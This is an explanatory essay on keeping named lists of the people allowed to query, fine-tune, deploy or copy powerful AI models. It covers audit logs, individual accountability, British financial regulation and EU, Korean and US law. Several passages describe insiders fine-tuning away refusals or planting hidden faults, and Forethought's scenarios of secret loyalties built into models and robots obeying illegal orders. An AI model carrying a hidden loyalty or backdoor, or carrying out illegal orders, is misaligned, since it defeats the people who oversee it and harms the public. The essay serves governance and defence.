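# Naming the people who may operate powerful AI systems inside institutions

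## What does it mean to name who may operate an AI system?

Naming the operators of an AI system means keeping a list of the individual people who may use, alter or deploy it, and holding each of them answerable for what they do with it. "Operator" here means a human being, though some laws use the word for companies. Police forces, hospitals, ordinary companies and AI laboratories all face the question of whether to keep such lists when some of their staff have access to a system that could do serious harm.

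An imaginary research institute has 1,000 staff and runs one powerful AI model on its own servers. Somebody has to decide who may do what with the model. About 600 biologists and chemists want to ask it questions. Ten software engineers want to adapt it to the institute's data. Four system administrators can already reach the model's files, since they can reach every file. One safety officer wants a version that answers dangerous questions, to find out what a malicious colleague could get from it. The remaining 385 people work in payroll, catering, legal affairs and so on, and some of them want help writing letters.

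Real institutions face a version of this when they use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of biology models. OpenAI's help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, describes how they get access. OpenAI approves the organisation, and a verified owner or administrator there authorises activation. An owner of the organisation's workspace (its shared area in ChatGPT) then switches the model on for approved users. Joining the workspace does not by itself give anyone the model, and users may not share their credentials. The imaginary institute has the harder job because it has the model itself in the building, while OpenAI's customers reach Rosalind over the internet.

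### The actions a permission can cover

"Permission to use the model" is too broad a phrase for the institute's purposes because it covers actions that differ enormously in the harm they allow.

Most staff only want to query the model, which means typing a request and reading the reply. The worst a querying employee can do is get help with a weapon or a large cyberattack. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) calls this direct catastrophic misuse. The model's training to refuse such requests and any filters around it make this harder. Queries can also do smaller harms, such as letting an employee snoop on patients if the model can read their files.

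Changing the model's standing instructions has a wider effect. Deployed models usually work under a system prompt, a text the model receives before each user's request, and one edit to it can alter the answers that all 600 scientists get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that staff inside AI companies can sometimes edit these prompts, adjust the model's behavioural guidelines or change the tools it connects to. An employee could make a system cause harm this way on purpose, or by accident with a badly worded prompt.

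Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It alters the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it leaves no edited text for a colleague to notice. Someone with this access could remove the model's refusals or train in a fault that appears only in certain circumstances. Delaney and colleagues also worry that an insider at a company that builds AI could sabotage the next model by poisoning its data or evaluations, and that the damage may compound and be hard to detect.

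Deploying a model means giving a group of users access to it or connecting it to code, data or machines. The harm it can do depends on what the deployer connects it to. Kwon and Casper mention internal systems that can change experimental code and launch training runs. Someone reading a bad answer in a chat window can reject it, but a model that can run commands may run a bad one without anyone reviewing it first.

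Anyone who copies the weights can run and alter the model elsewhere, so they gain all the other powers at once and the institute can't take any of them back. Delaney and colleagues want companies to count the people with access to weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which an institution could easily forget.

The remaining request, the safety officer's, is for a helpful-only model, a version without the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests. There are good reasons to have one. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of its Claude Mythos Preview model in a trial of how much the model could help with virology protocols. A helpful-only model needs its own entry on any list because typing the same question into it can be more dangerous, since it may fully answer what the ordinary version refuses. Versions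 with weaker safeguards are also available outside AI companies. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers vetted institutions a less restricted version of its services, though that version may not be helpful-only.

Much of the writing on these dangers concerns internal use, meaning an AI company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) observes that some of these models never reach the public. One definition it collects allows for a few outside experts among an internal model's users, so a list of operators has to include guests and contractors as well as staff.

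### Four ways to grant access

The institute could open the model to all staff, so that employment is the only test. This policy costs nothing to run and is probably right for a program that drafts letters. With a powerful model, however, it gives access to 385 people who don't need it. That increases the insider threat, which is the risk that someone with legitimate access misuses, steals or sabotages what they can reach.

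Role-based access ties permission to a job or team, with no separate approval of the individual. A new chemist, for example, gets the model on the first day because all chemists there have it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST, describes how users inherit the privileges of their role. Roles are easier to administer than individual permissions, and NIST explains elsewhere that keeping a separate access list for every user can be costly and prone to error. According to the catalogue, though, people in a role may get more access than their work requires. Users can also hold several roles, and OpenAI warns Rosalind customers that a user may still get a permission through one role when it is set to "off" in another.

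Named authorisation is a rule that only people individually listed and approved may carry out a given action on a system. For each of the ten engineers, someone decides whether that person needs to fine-tune the model and for how long, and records the decision. Each approval covers a specific action, so approval to query the model does not include approval to fine-tune it.

Named authorisation differs from role-based access in that someone has made a decision about each particular person. The two can look the same on a screen. A workspace owner setting up Rosalind puts approved users into a group and assigns the group a role. The software is using role-based access, but a person chose who went into the group. Conversely, a manager can add a whole department to a "named" list in one click, without considering anyone individually.

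Two-person approval also requires a second authorised person to agree before the action goes ahead. NIST, which calls it dual authorisation, suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to weigh the risk of delay where public safety needs an immediate response. Two-person approval suits copying the weights, which people rarely need to do and cannot undo, but it would be impractical for 600 scientists asking questions all day.

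So the institute might well authorize people by role for ordinary queries, by name for fine-tuning, deployment, the system prompt and the helpful-only version, and by name with a second approver for the weights. Unless software enforces these rules, the institute depends on its four system administrators to follow them voluntarily, because they can access the files whether or not they are on the list.

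The institute also needs a plan for emergencies, such as when a patient is in danger and the only authorised engineer is on a plane. Emergency access is temporary and needs no prior approval, but the institute records it and reviews it afterwards. NIST provides for an audited override of this sort when human life is threatened. It also provides for emergency accounts to expire automatically after a set period, rather than waiting for an administrator to remove them.

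### What makes a person answerable

A list of people who may operate an AI system makes individuals accountable only if there is also an audit log, someone reviews it, and there are consequences when the review finds something wrong. Suppose an institute's model refuses on Friday to answer a question about making a virus more transmissible, then answers it on Monday because someone fine-tuned the refusals away over the weekend.

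If an institute has no list of who may operate its AI system, the log may show exactly which engineer used it, but not whether she was allowed to. If she thought she was and her manager disagrees, there is no document to settle the question, and punishing her would be unfair.

If an institution lists ten engineers who may operate a system but keeps no log, it cannot tell which of them took a given action. An audit log is a record of who did what on a system, when, and for what stated reason. NIST requires similar contents: the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of anyone involved. It does not require the stated reason, but including one is useful because it gives a reviewer something to check the action against. The log's purpose is attribution, which means tracing an action to the person responsible for it. A shared account defeats this purpose even if the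 logging is otherwise perfect, because all ten engineers appear in the record as the same user. A log also fails if the people it covers can edit it. NIST notes that people with privileged access may tamper with the records of their own conduct, and it suggests remedies such as storing the log on a separate system and letting only a few of the privileged users manage it.

Without a review, nobody reads the log entry recorded on Saturday. The institute learns of the change only because a scientist happens to ask the right question on Monday, and a subtler change could go unnoticed for a year. Under NIST's version of this control, the organisation must specify how often it will examine the log, what it will look for, and who will receive the findings.

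If a reviewer's memo has no consequence, the engineer keeps her access and the next reviewer has less reason to write one. Consequences short of dismissal could include losing access for a month, retraining, or changing a rule that turns out to have been unclear. If someone poses a serious risk, NIST calls for the organisation to disable their account within a set time.

### Who answers for what

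The engineer who uses the system is the operator, and she answers for what she did with it. The person who put her on the list answers for whether it was reasonable to trust her with fine-tuning, given the information available then. An executive above them both answers for whether the institute had a sensible rule, enough people to review the logs, and the will to act on what the reviewers found. An approver can do the job well and still approve someone who later misuses a model, and an approver's carelessness does not excuse an operator's misuse.

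Some products build part of this split into the account. Anthropic's service for government agencies gives every user a role, which sets what they may administer, and a seat tier, which sets which models they may use. A person can therefore grant access to models without having it themselves. The reviewer should also be separate. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* tells organisations not to let the staff who administer access also administer audits. Small teams struggle to keep these roles apart. In a university lab on OpenAI's academic plan, the principal investigator or lab lead controls access, and may well also use the system and head the lab.

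Legal terms can obscure the difference between a person and an institution. The EU AI Act places duties on a "deployer", which may be a person, a public authority, an agency or another body, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. When a hospital uses a system, the deployer is usually the hospital, so the term doesn't specify who at the hospital has to explain what happened.

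### Who gets to see the list

The institute can keep its list private, show it to a regulator, or publish it. A private list is enough for internal discipline, but it does little for outsiders, who cannot tell whether it exists, whether anyone follows it, or whether somebody rewrote it after an accident. Kwon and Casper point out more generally that regulators and the public learn about AI companies' internal systems only when the companies choose to disclose them.

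Disclosure does not have to include names, however. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) includes the question of who has access to internal models, but would let developers answer with the approximate number of employees, their seniority and the restrictions on each tier. Delaney and colleagues likewise ask for an approximate headcount for each kind of access, and another for helpful-only versions. They would put these in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious insider could use details of a company's defences against insiders. Publishing the names of people who can copy the weights would be riskier still, because outsiders would know whom to bribe or threaten. A middle course would be to let a regulator inspect the names on request and give the public only totals.

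### "High-risk" and "powerful"

All this assumes the institute knows which of its systems need a list. People tend to call such systems "high-risk" or "powerful", but the two terms cover different systems.

High-risk AI is AI that a law or an institution singles out because its misuse or failure could do serious harm. Under the EU AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that must pass an outside assessment under certain EU laws. A system is also high-risk if it appears in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission's *General principles for classification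 of high-risk AI systems* explains as the use that the provider describes in its own documentation.

A model's power depends on what it can do, regardless of what its maker intended. The Act covers powerful models in a separate category, general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* ties that category to "high impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability here, because a helpful-only model and its safety-trained counterpart may have used nearly the same amount.

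The two categories overlap only in part. According to *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, Annex III covers uses in education and vocational training, so a simple program that ranks applicants to a technical college can be high-risk even though it would be useless to someone planning a cyberattack. A very capable model that helps chemists read the literature may fall outside Annex III. If it is still a prototype, it may fall outside the other category too, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the same capable model is used to screen job applicants, it may belong to both categories.

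So the reasons for wanting names differ. A rejected applicant may want to know which official relied on the admissions program's ranking. With the powerful model, the worry is what an operator could make it do to people who have never heard of the institute. An institution that based its list only on the legal category could name the admissions clerk and leave out the engineer with the helpful-only version.

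## Why hold individuals to account and not only the institution?

Victims of a badly run AI system can sue the hospital or company that ran it, and a regulator can fine that institution, without anyone establishing which employee did what. A list of named operators takes work to maintain and exposes the people on it, so it should achieve something that suing or fining the institution doesn't. The three main arguments for a list concern harms that many people cause together, the growing damage one insider can do, and the danger that an institution's leaders will misuse its AI, and each argument supports a somewhat different list.

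### Harms with many contributors

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson pointed out that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. This is known as the problem of many hands.

Take the institute whose model began answering questions about making a virus more transmissible. Suppose a manager had asked for fewer refusals, an engineer had fine-tuned the model to refuse less often, an administrator had deployed the new version without testing it, and the director had cut funding for log reviews. On the usual view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. But the engineer was following instructions, and the administrator didn't know what the fine-tuning had done. The manager only wanted the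 model to stop refusing harmless questions, and the director has never used the model. None of them caused the whole harm and each has an excuse, so nobody is held responsible.

AI tends to increase the number of people who contribute to a system's results. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) updates a 1996 essay by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper. Nissenbaum observed that no single person at a software company makes all the decisions, that separate teams write separate parts, and that the result depends on other people's programs and hardware. With machine learning, one group may choose the data, another may train the model and a third may monitor it in use. All of them may have started from a model that another company trained, and that company's staff won't be on the institute's list. Cooper and colleagues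 still regard tracing the resulting harms as a technical problem that people can solve.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks most of the excuses individuals give are weaker than they sound. "Somebody else would have done it" fails because everyone in the chain could say it, and if it excused each of them, nobody would be responsible. Executives cannot plead ignorance if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, so the director who cut the log reviews can be held responsible without having foreseen that particular weekend's fine-tuning. People who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. It also helps to describe the harm narrowly, because the person who skipped the test can be held responsible for that even if nobody is responsible for "the outbreak".

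The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, people's combined actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible, so no record could identify a responsible person. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The institute's case looks like fragmentation, and a record of approvals together with an audit log would show who was responsible for which features.

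Thompson concedes that the damage may far exceed the sum of everyone's faults. Thompson therefore proposes designating overseers in advance to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone knows to blame them, even if others directly caused the harm. The overseers should be independent and also know the organisation well, which is hard to combine because people mostly learn how a place really works from friends inside it. For the institute, the many-hands argument supports naming the person in charge of the access rules more strongly than naming all ten engineers.

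Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, uses the official commission on the September 11 attacks as an example of what happens when no individuals are named. The commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals. It blamed a "failure of imagination", among other things, and wrote that "information was not shared". Thompson objects that reformers could not tell from this which jobs to redesign. A co-chair later said that a list of bad actors would have destroyed the commission. That may well be true, but it is also a reason to settle who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong, when nobody's reputation yet depends on the answer.

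### What one insider can do

AI lets one person do what used to take a team. Breaking into dozens of companies, for instance, required several people with different skills. Each was also a safeguard, because any of them could refuse to help, tell someone about the plan or make a mistake that exposed it. If a model does their work, one willing employee may be able to carry out the attack alone.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. The report estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of an expert-level system, assuming that such systems need no more computation than a human brain.

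Misuse is more likely when it takes fewer people. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would misuse a dangerous model given the chance, and an institute opens the model to its 600 scientists. The chance that enough of them are willing is about 2% if the misuse takes three people and about 45% if it takes one. Limiting access to ten people lowers the 45% to 1%. These numbers are invented and only illustrative, since real employees influence each other and institutions don't know the true rate.

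However, that improvement comes from the list being short, and ten anonymous operators would give the same 1%. Naming them helps further only if the approver screens out someone who would have misused the model, or if operators behave better because they expect a reviewer to identify them.

There is evidence that AI amplifies what one person can do, though the clearest case here involves outsiders. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites an operation in late 2025 that Anthropic disclosed. A Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model, with custom software around it, to automate most of an attack on about thirty targets. So AI can take over much of a team's work. But the attackers had a state behind them, and RUSI stresses that tools and operator skill still matter a great deal, so the case doesn't establish that a disgruntled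 payroll clerk could have done the same.

A malicious employee might also download a free model at home instead of using the institute's. According to RUSI, the gap between open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and the best closed ones has narrowed sharply, and some open models score nearly as well on cyber tests. The amplification argument for a list is therefore strongest when the institute's model is more capable than any free one, or when it connects to something outsiders can't reach, such as patient records or laboratory controls.

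### When the insider runs the place

Even dictators rely on soldiers to obey and officials to carry out policy. If enough of them refuse, a coup fails. Forethought argues that AI could remove this check.

A leader can replace people with openly loyal AI systems. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state presses for military robots to follow presidential orders, and the developers train the robots to obey both the president and the law without specifying which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

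A secret loyalty would be harder to notice. A chief executive who had replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army could later buy one of them.

A handful of executives or officials might be the only people with access to a model that can hack or plan far better than anyone else's. They could use it to win power by more traditional means, even if the army used no AI. Exclusive access would also help them hide secret loyalties, because outside auditors would have weaker tools for finding them.

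Forethought wrote in April 2025 that these scenarios required AI much more advanced than existed then, and that anyone planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model at the time would have struggled to conceal it. The scenarios that end with robots surrounding the presidential palace also require militaries to deploy fully autonomous weapons, probably in a hurry. They don't require a fully automated army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene. Even someone who doubts these scenarios can accept the narrower claim that a leader who needs fewer people's cooperation has fewer people to restrain them.

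That smaller claim is enough to explain why Forethought wants security that holds against senior executives. A junior engineer who wants a helpful-only model for private purposes has to steal it, but a chief executive can ask for it on the grounds that it will save time. The chief executive can also ask for the monitoring to stop on the grounds that logs create legal risk, and the people who might object to either request are the chief executive's own employees.

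Most of Forethought's remedies would make the executive depend on other people again. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. Helpful-only models would sit behind an interface that logs every use, or require more than one person's permission. Right after training, staff would compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters them, and keep copies in several safe places. Reviewers of the usage logs would see each user's role and duties, since a request that is normal for a security researcher may be strange for a vice-president. A company could also decide never to train a helpful-only model, but technical staff fine-tune models all the time and any such run might produce one, a problem Forethought does not claim to have solved.

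Forethought admits that a determined leader could still remove many of these protections. Its most convincing reply is that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would take power if it came easily but would not dismantle a security system to get it. Two-person approval offers little protection against anyone more determined if the second person owes their job to the first. At least one approver or reviewer needs to be someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

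### The argument after Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. This made part of Forethought's worry concrete, because a small number of people now had an unusually powerful cyber capability, and an attacker with something similar would need fewer accomplices. Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but it also let a private company decide which organisations' defence to prioritise.

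RUSI describes an executive order in early June that set up a voluntary scheme for the US government to preview new models before any other partner. The threshold for which models it covers is classified. On June 12 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who work for Anthropic. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to avoid the difficulties of complying.

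A nationality rule is nearly the opposite of named authorisation. It shut out trusted engineers without anyone considering them individually, and it would have admitted any American who meant harm. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of access, and asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what recourse excluded people have. An institution drawing up its own list of operators should be able to answer the same questions.

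### Might it be enough to punish the institution?

Holding only the institution liable may be enough for ordinary accidents. The institution usually has more money than its employees and can change its own procedures, and nobody has to single out an individual who may have done little wrong.

Thompson argues that organisations cannot suffer or reform except through their members. If the organisation alone is responsible, either all of its members are equally to blame or all of them have an excuse, and the careful engineer has no more protection than the reckless one. Thompson does not object to fining organisations, but thinks individuals should be held responsible too. Organisations can also come to see fines as a routine expense. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has suggested that individual accountability could help dispel that view.

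No institute could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the threat of liability can only help with the worst harms by deterring them. And if the chief executive misuses the model, the organisation that pays the fine is itself partly a victim.

### Does a short list concentrate power?

A shorter list means fewer people can misuse a system, but it also gives those few a greater advantage over everyone else. Forethought itself considers a dangerous capability in the hands of a single actor the worst arrangement for coup risk, and recommends sharing such capabilities with several trusted parties, such as auditors and representatives of different branches of government. It would even prefer that nobody have access than that one actor have it exclusively, provided that no one can get around the guardrails. A similar worry has come up in the later debate about keeping the strongest models inside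 AI companies.

This objection is partly right. The calculation behind the 1% figure treated all ten people as equally dangerous, but one of them might be the director and the other nine might do whatever the director says. Ten operators who answer to different managers, with an outside auditor able to use the same model, are much safer than ten loyalists. Naming still has one advantage here. If the rules require a recorded approval for everyone, the director's access must also appear on the list, and a reviewer can see that it has no second approver.

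### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the energy of a crash. The researcher Madeleine Elish has applied the idea to people, and AIhub summarises her "moral crumple zone" as the position that absorbs liability when an automated system fails. For example, a junior clinician might have to approve one of an AI system's treatment suggestions every twenty seconds. If a bad one gets through, the log shows the clinician's name but not the name of the manager who chose the pace.

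AIhub adds that the clinician who takes all the blame for a missed error has probably been catching the system's other errors all along, and that the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability.

Named authorisation could easily make this worse, since it supplies a name for every action. The best reply is the usual principle that people are responsible for what they could have done differently. An operator without the time, training or authority to reject the system's output therefore bears little responsibility, while whoever arranged the work bears a lot. This is fine in principle, but an institution under pressure after an accident may prefer to blame the person whose name is already in the log.

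### Britain's experiment with naming executives

Naming the people at the top can keep blame from shifting to their subordinates. Britain has done this in finance since 2016. A parliamentary commission had concluded that senior bankers avoided accountability for the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", an example of the problem of many hands. The resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime covered banks first, insurers fully from December 2018, and most other financial firms a year later.

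*Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how the regime works. It was published by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Chief executives, finance chiefs, chairs of risk committees and other senior managers each have a written statement of their responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of how these fit together. Some responsibilities, such as whistleblowing arrangements and outsourcing, must belong to a named senior manager. A regulator approves each senior manager's appointment. For the next tier down, which includes staff who approve trading algorithms, the firm itself certifies every year that each person is fit for the role.

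The duty of responsibility requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the rules. A failure there does not automatically make them culpable. In judging what was reasonable, the PRA may consider the firm's size and complexity, and whether the manager delegated work sensibly and then monitored it. A manager who delegates a task therefore keeps some responsibility for it. For an AI institute, the equivalent would be to ask the director what they did to make sure someone tested new versions of the model and read the logs.

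In the PRA's survey on the SMCR, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms reported a change for the better in the industry's behaviour. The PRA itself advised some caution in reading these answers. Lindsay Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, complained that the sample was less than a tenth of about 1,500 firms. The bigger problem is that respondents were answering their own regulator, which gave them a reason to answer favourably.

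The Banking Standards Board has better evidence. It asked employees whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and the share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is encouraging, but the survey covered a wider population by the end of the period and had no comparison group. The data on pay are weaker still. Between 2014 and 2018 firms reported nearly 400 incidents that led them to cut somebody's variable pay, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had led to more of these cuts.

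Punishment was rare. Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and the finished cases mostly concerned breaches of older standards. The journalist Huw Jones reported that lawyers were surprised by how few sanctions there had been. In the best-known case, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for trying to unmask a whistleblower. Because Staley's offence was personal, the case gives little evidence of whether regulators would punish an executive for failing to supervise others. The PRA describes the regime as mainly a tool for supervision. Its staff ask which senior manager must fix a problem, and about 70% of supervisors found that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

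The figures on discipline are the most relevant to the crumple zone. In roughly four and a half years, firms notified the PRA of action against 16 senior managers and 104 of the certified staff below them for breaking conduct rules. Because the certified group is much larger, these counts can't show whether blame was still being passed down to less senior staff. The PRA also thought the total number of notifications looked modest. There was a sign, too, that naming people can lead to excessive punishment. Firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in the references that employers must exchange, and the PRA wondered whether some firms were using these references in a needlessly punitive way.

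HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025), published in July, set out the government's plans to lighten the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published the following April, set out its decisions. The government and the regulators aim to halve the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. A large majority of the 58 respondents wanted the certification rules removed from the statute. Firms with many certified staff reported thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority said certification supports a culture of accountability below the top tier.

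The government sided with the majority. It plans to remove certification from the statute and let regulators write lighter rules in its place. It will also repeal the detailed statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities and for reporting conduct breaches, leaving regulators to decide what to require. Firms will be able to appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval, though those managers' duties will not change. The regulators have already made the changes that did not need legislation. Most of the changes in *PS26/6* (2026), from the FCA, the conduct regulator that runs the regime with the PRA, took effect on April 24. According to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026), an accountancy firm's summary, the King's Speech in May included the plan to halve the burden in a new financial services bill.

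After ten years, Britain is keeping its system of named executives but cutting back the yearly certification paperwork on everyone below them. Most requests for this change came from firms and trade bodies that bear the cost, so their low opinion of certificates is not independent evidence that certificates fail. Still, Britain's experience suggests that an AI institute would do better to record real decisions about a few people than to renew 600 approvals every January.

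Some respondents warned that if regulators cut the number of senior roles too sharply, some risks might have no clear owner and the remaining managers might carry a disproportionate share of responsibility. Several firms also said that the prospect of personal accountability deters candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. An institute that made one "head of AI" answer for everything its model did might have trouble filling the job, and whoever took it could end up being blamed for failures they had little control over.

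## Where does the law already require named people?

Some laws on risky tools already require an organisation to name someone to supervise a system, and others require it to record who used one. The strictest laws let a person handle the tool only after a government has approved them individually. Useful questions about each rule are whom it names and for which action, who approves them, who sees the name, and what happens after a breach.

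AI laws mostly require no more than supervisors and records. Older rules on pathogens, radioactive medicine and share-trading software come closest to requiring institutions to authorise people by name.

### Supervisors of high-risk AI

The EU AI Act uses "operator" for providers, manufacturers, deployers, importers and distributors, which are nearly always companies or public bodies. But Article 26(2), as amended, requires deployers of high-risk AI to assign human oversight to individual people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the amended text.

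Article 26 does not require a list of users, published or private. A hospital where 200 doctors use a high-risk diagnostic system could assign three of them to oversee it and keep no list of the other 197. The hospital picks the overseers, and the Act expressly leaves it free to organise its own resources for oversight.

Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice when they are trusting the output too readily, override it, and stop the system. These powers, at least on paper, make it fairer to hold overseers answerable than to hold the clinician in the moral crumple zone answerable. Providers must also write down the responsibilities of their managers and other staff, though a chart of job titles might be enough.

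As passed in 2024, the Act allows deployers that violate Article 26 to be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the example, the hospital would pay the fine and decide for itself whether to discipline an overseer.

The imaginary research institute might not have to do any of this. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system goes on the market. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So the Act might not cover some of the places where a list of operators would be most useful.

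The high-risk duties do not apply to anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Cuatrecasas adds that a supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

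South Korea requires less supervision than the EU in some respects, but it requires businesses to make the supervisor's name public. Its AI Basic Act and implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, explains that a business providing "high-impact" AI must post the names and contact details of the people who manage and supervise the AI on its premises or website. The business must also keep documents on its safety measures for five years. High-impact areas include health care, drinking water, nuclear safety, hiring and loans, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

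A rejected loan applicant can learn from the published name whom to contact, but not which employee handled the application. People who only receive an AI product or service have no duties under the Act. The business chooses its own manager, and the science ministry doesn't vet that person, though it can confirm whether a system counts as high-impact.

Naming a manager on a website could be a formality unless the manager has the power to intervene. The ministry's draft rules, published in September 2025, called for human supervisors to be able to interrupt a system and undo its changes, and for staff to know when to raise a problem, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. A manager with those tools could fairly be held responsible for not using them.

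The ministry can order a business to correct a breach, and a business that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary, reports a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines unless a case involves serious social harm, such as loss of life. The fine is negligible for a large company, so any pressure to comply probably comes from the embarrassment of a public order.

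### Records of who used a system

The EU's most specific rule about individuals concerns remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12(3)(d), which artificialintelligenceact.eu lists with the same postponed start date, requires that the system be able to log who those people were.

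This resembles two-person approval, but the two people approve the search result, not the search itself. The log must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, and what input led to a match. It doesn't have to show who ran the search. If an officer looks up a neighbour out of curiosity and takes no official action, nobody has to verify the result, and the log may contain no name. A police force can and should record more than the minimum.

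The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of face recognition, so with this exception the rule could bind mainly the organisations that use the technology least. Where the exception applies, it is also unclear whom the log must identify, because Article 12 refers to the two people who do the check under Article 14.

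For some police searches, the Act instead requires permission from a judicial or administrative authority. Police must request it, either beforehand or within 48 hours, when they use biometric identification on recorded material to look for a particular suspect or convicted person. They don't need it to make a first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The authority reviews the search, not the officer running it, so an untrustworthy officer with a good case would get permission. However, police must document each use in the case file and show that record to regulators on request, except for sensitive operational details.

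In California, section 13663 of the Penal Code, added by SB 524, requires police agencies to keep an audit trail when they use AI to draft reports from body-camera recordings, car cameras or an officer's dictation. The trail must identify the person who used AI to create the report and any footage that went into it, and the agency must keep it for as long as it keeps the report. In the EU, by comparison, deployers may delete their logs after six months unless other law or the system's purpose calls for longer.

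The report must also name the AI program, and the officer who prepared the report must sign it to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are true. Anyone who reads the report, including a defence lawyer, can see who vouched for it. The agency keeps the audit trail, and the section doesn't specify who else may inspect it. Nobody has to approve the officer in advance, and the section sets no penalty for a breach.

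An earlier version of the law would also have recorded everyone who changed a report, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the Assembly narrowed the audit trail before passing the bill. Agencies must still keep the AI's first draft, so a lawyer who obtained it could compare it with the final report and see that, for example, a sentence about the suspect's hands had changed. The audit trail wouldn't necessarily show who made the change, but the officer who signed the report would have to answer for it.

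The bill's sponsor was the California Public Defenders Association, whose members could use such records to challenge police accounts. Its director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California State Senate press release that police narratives often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors. A record made at the time is enough for challenging those errors, but it would do less to keep the software from an officer who should never have had it.

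### Approval before anyone touches the pathogen

The clearest legal example of named authorisation is the US rule for laboratories that handle "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins the government considers especially dangerous. Nobody may have access to one without individual federal approval. The rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*.

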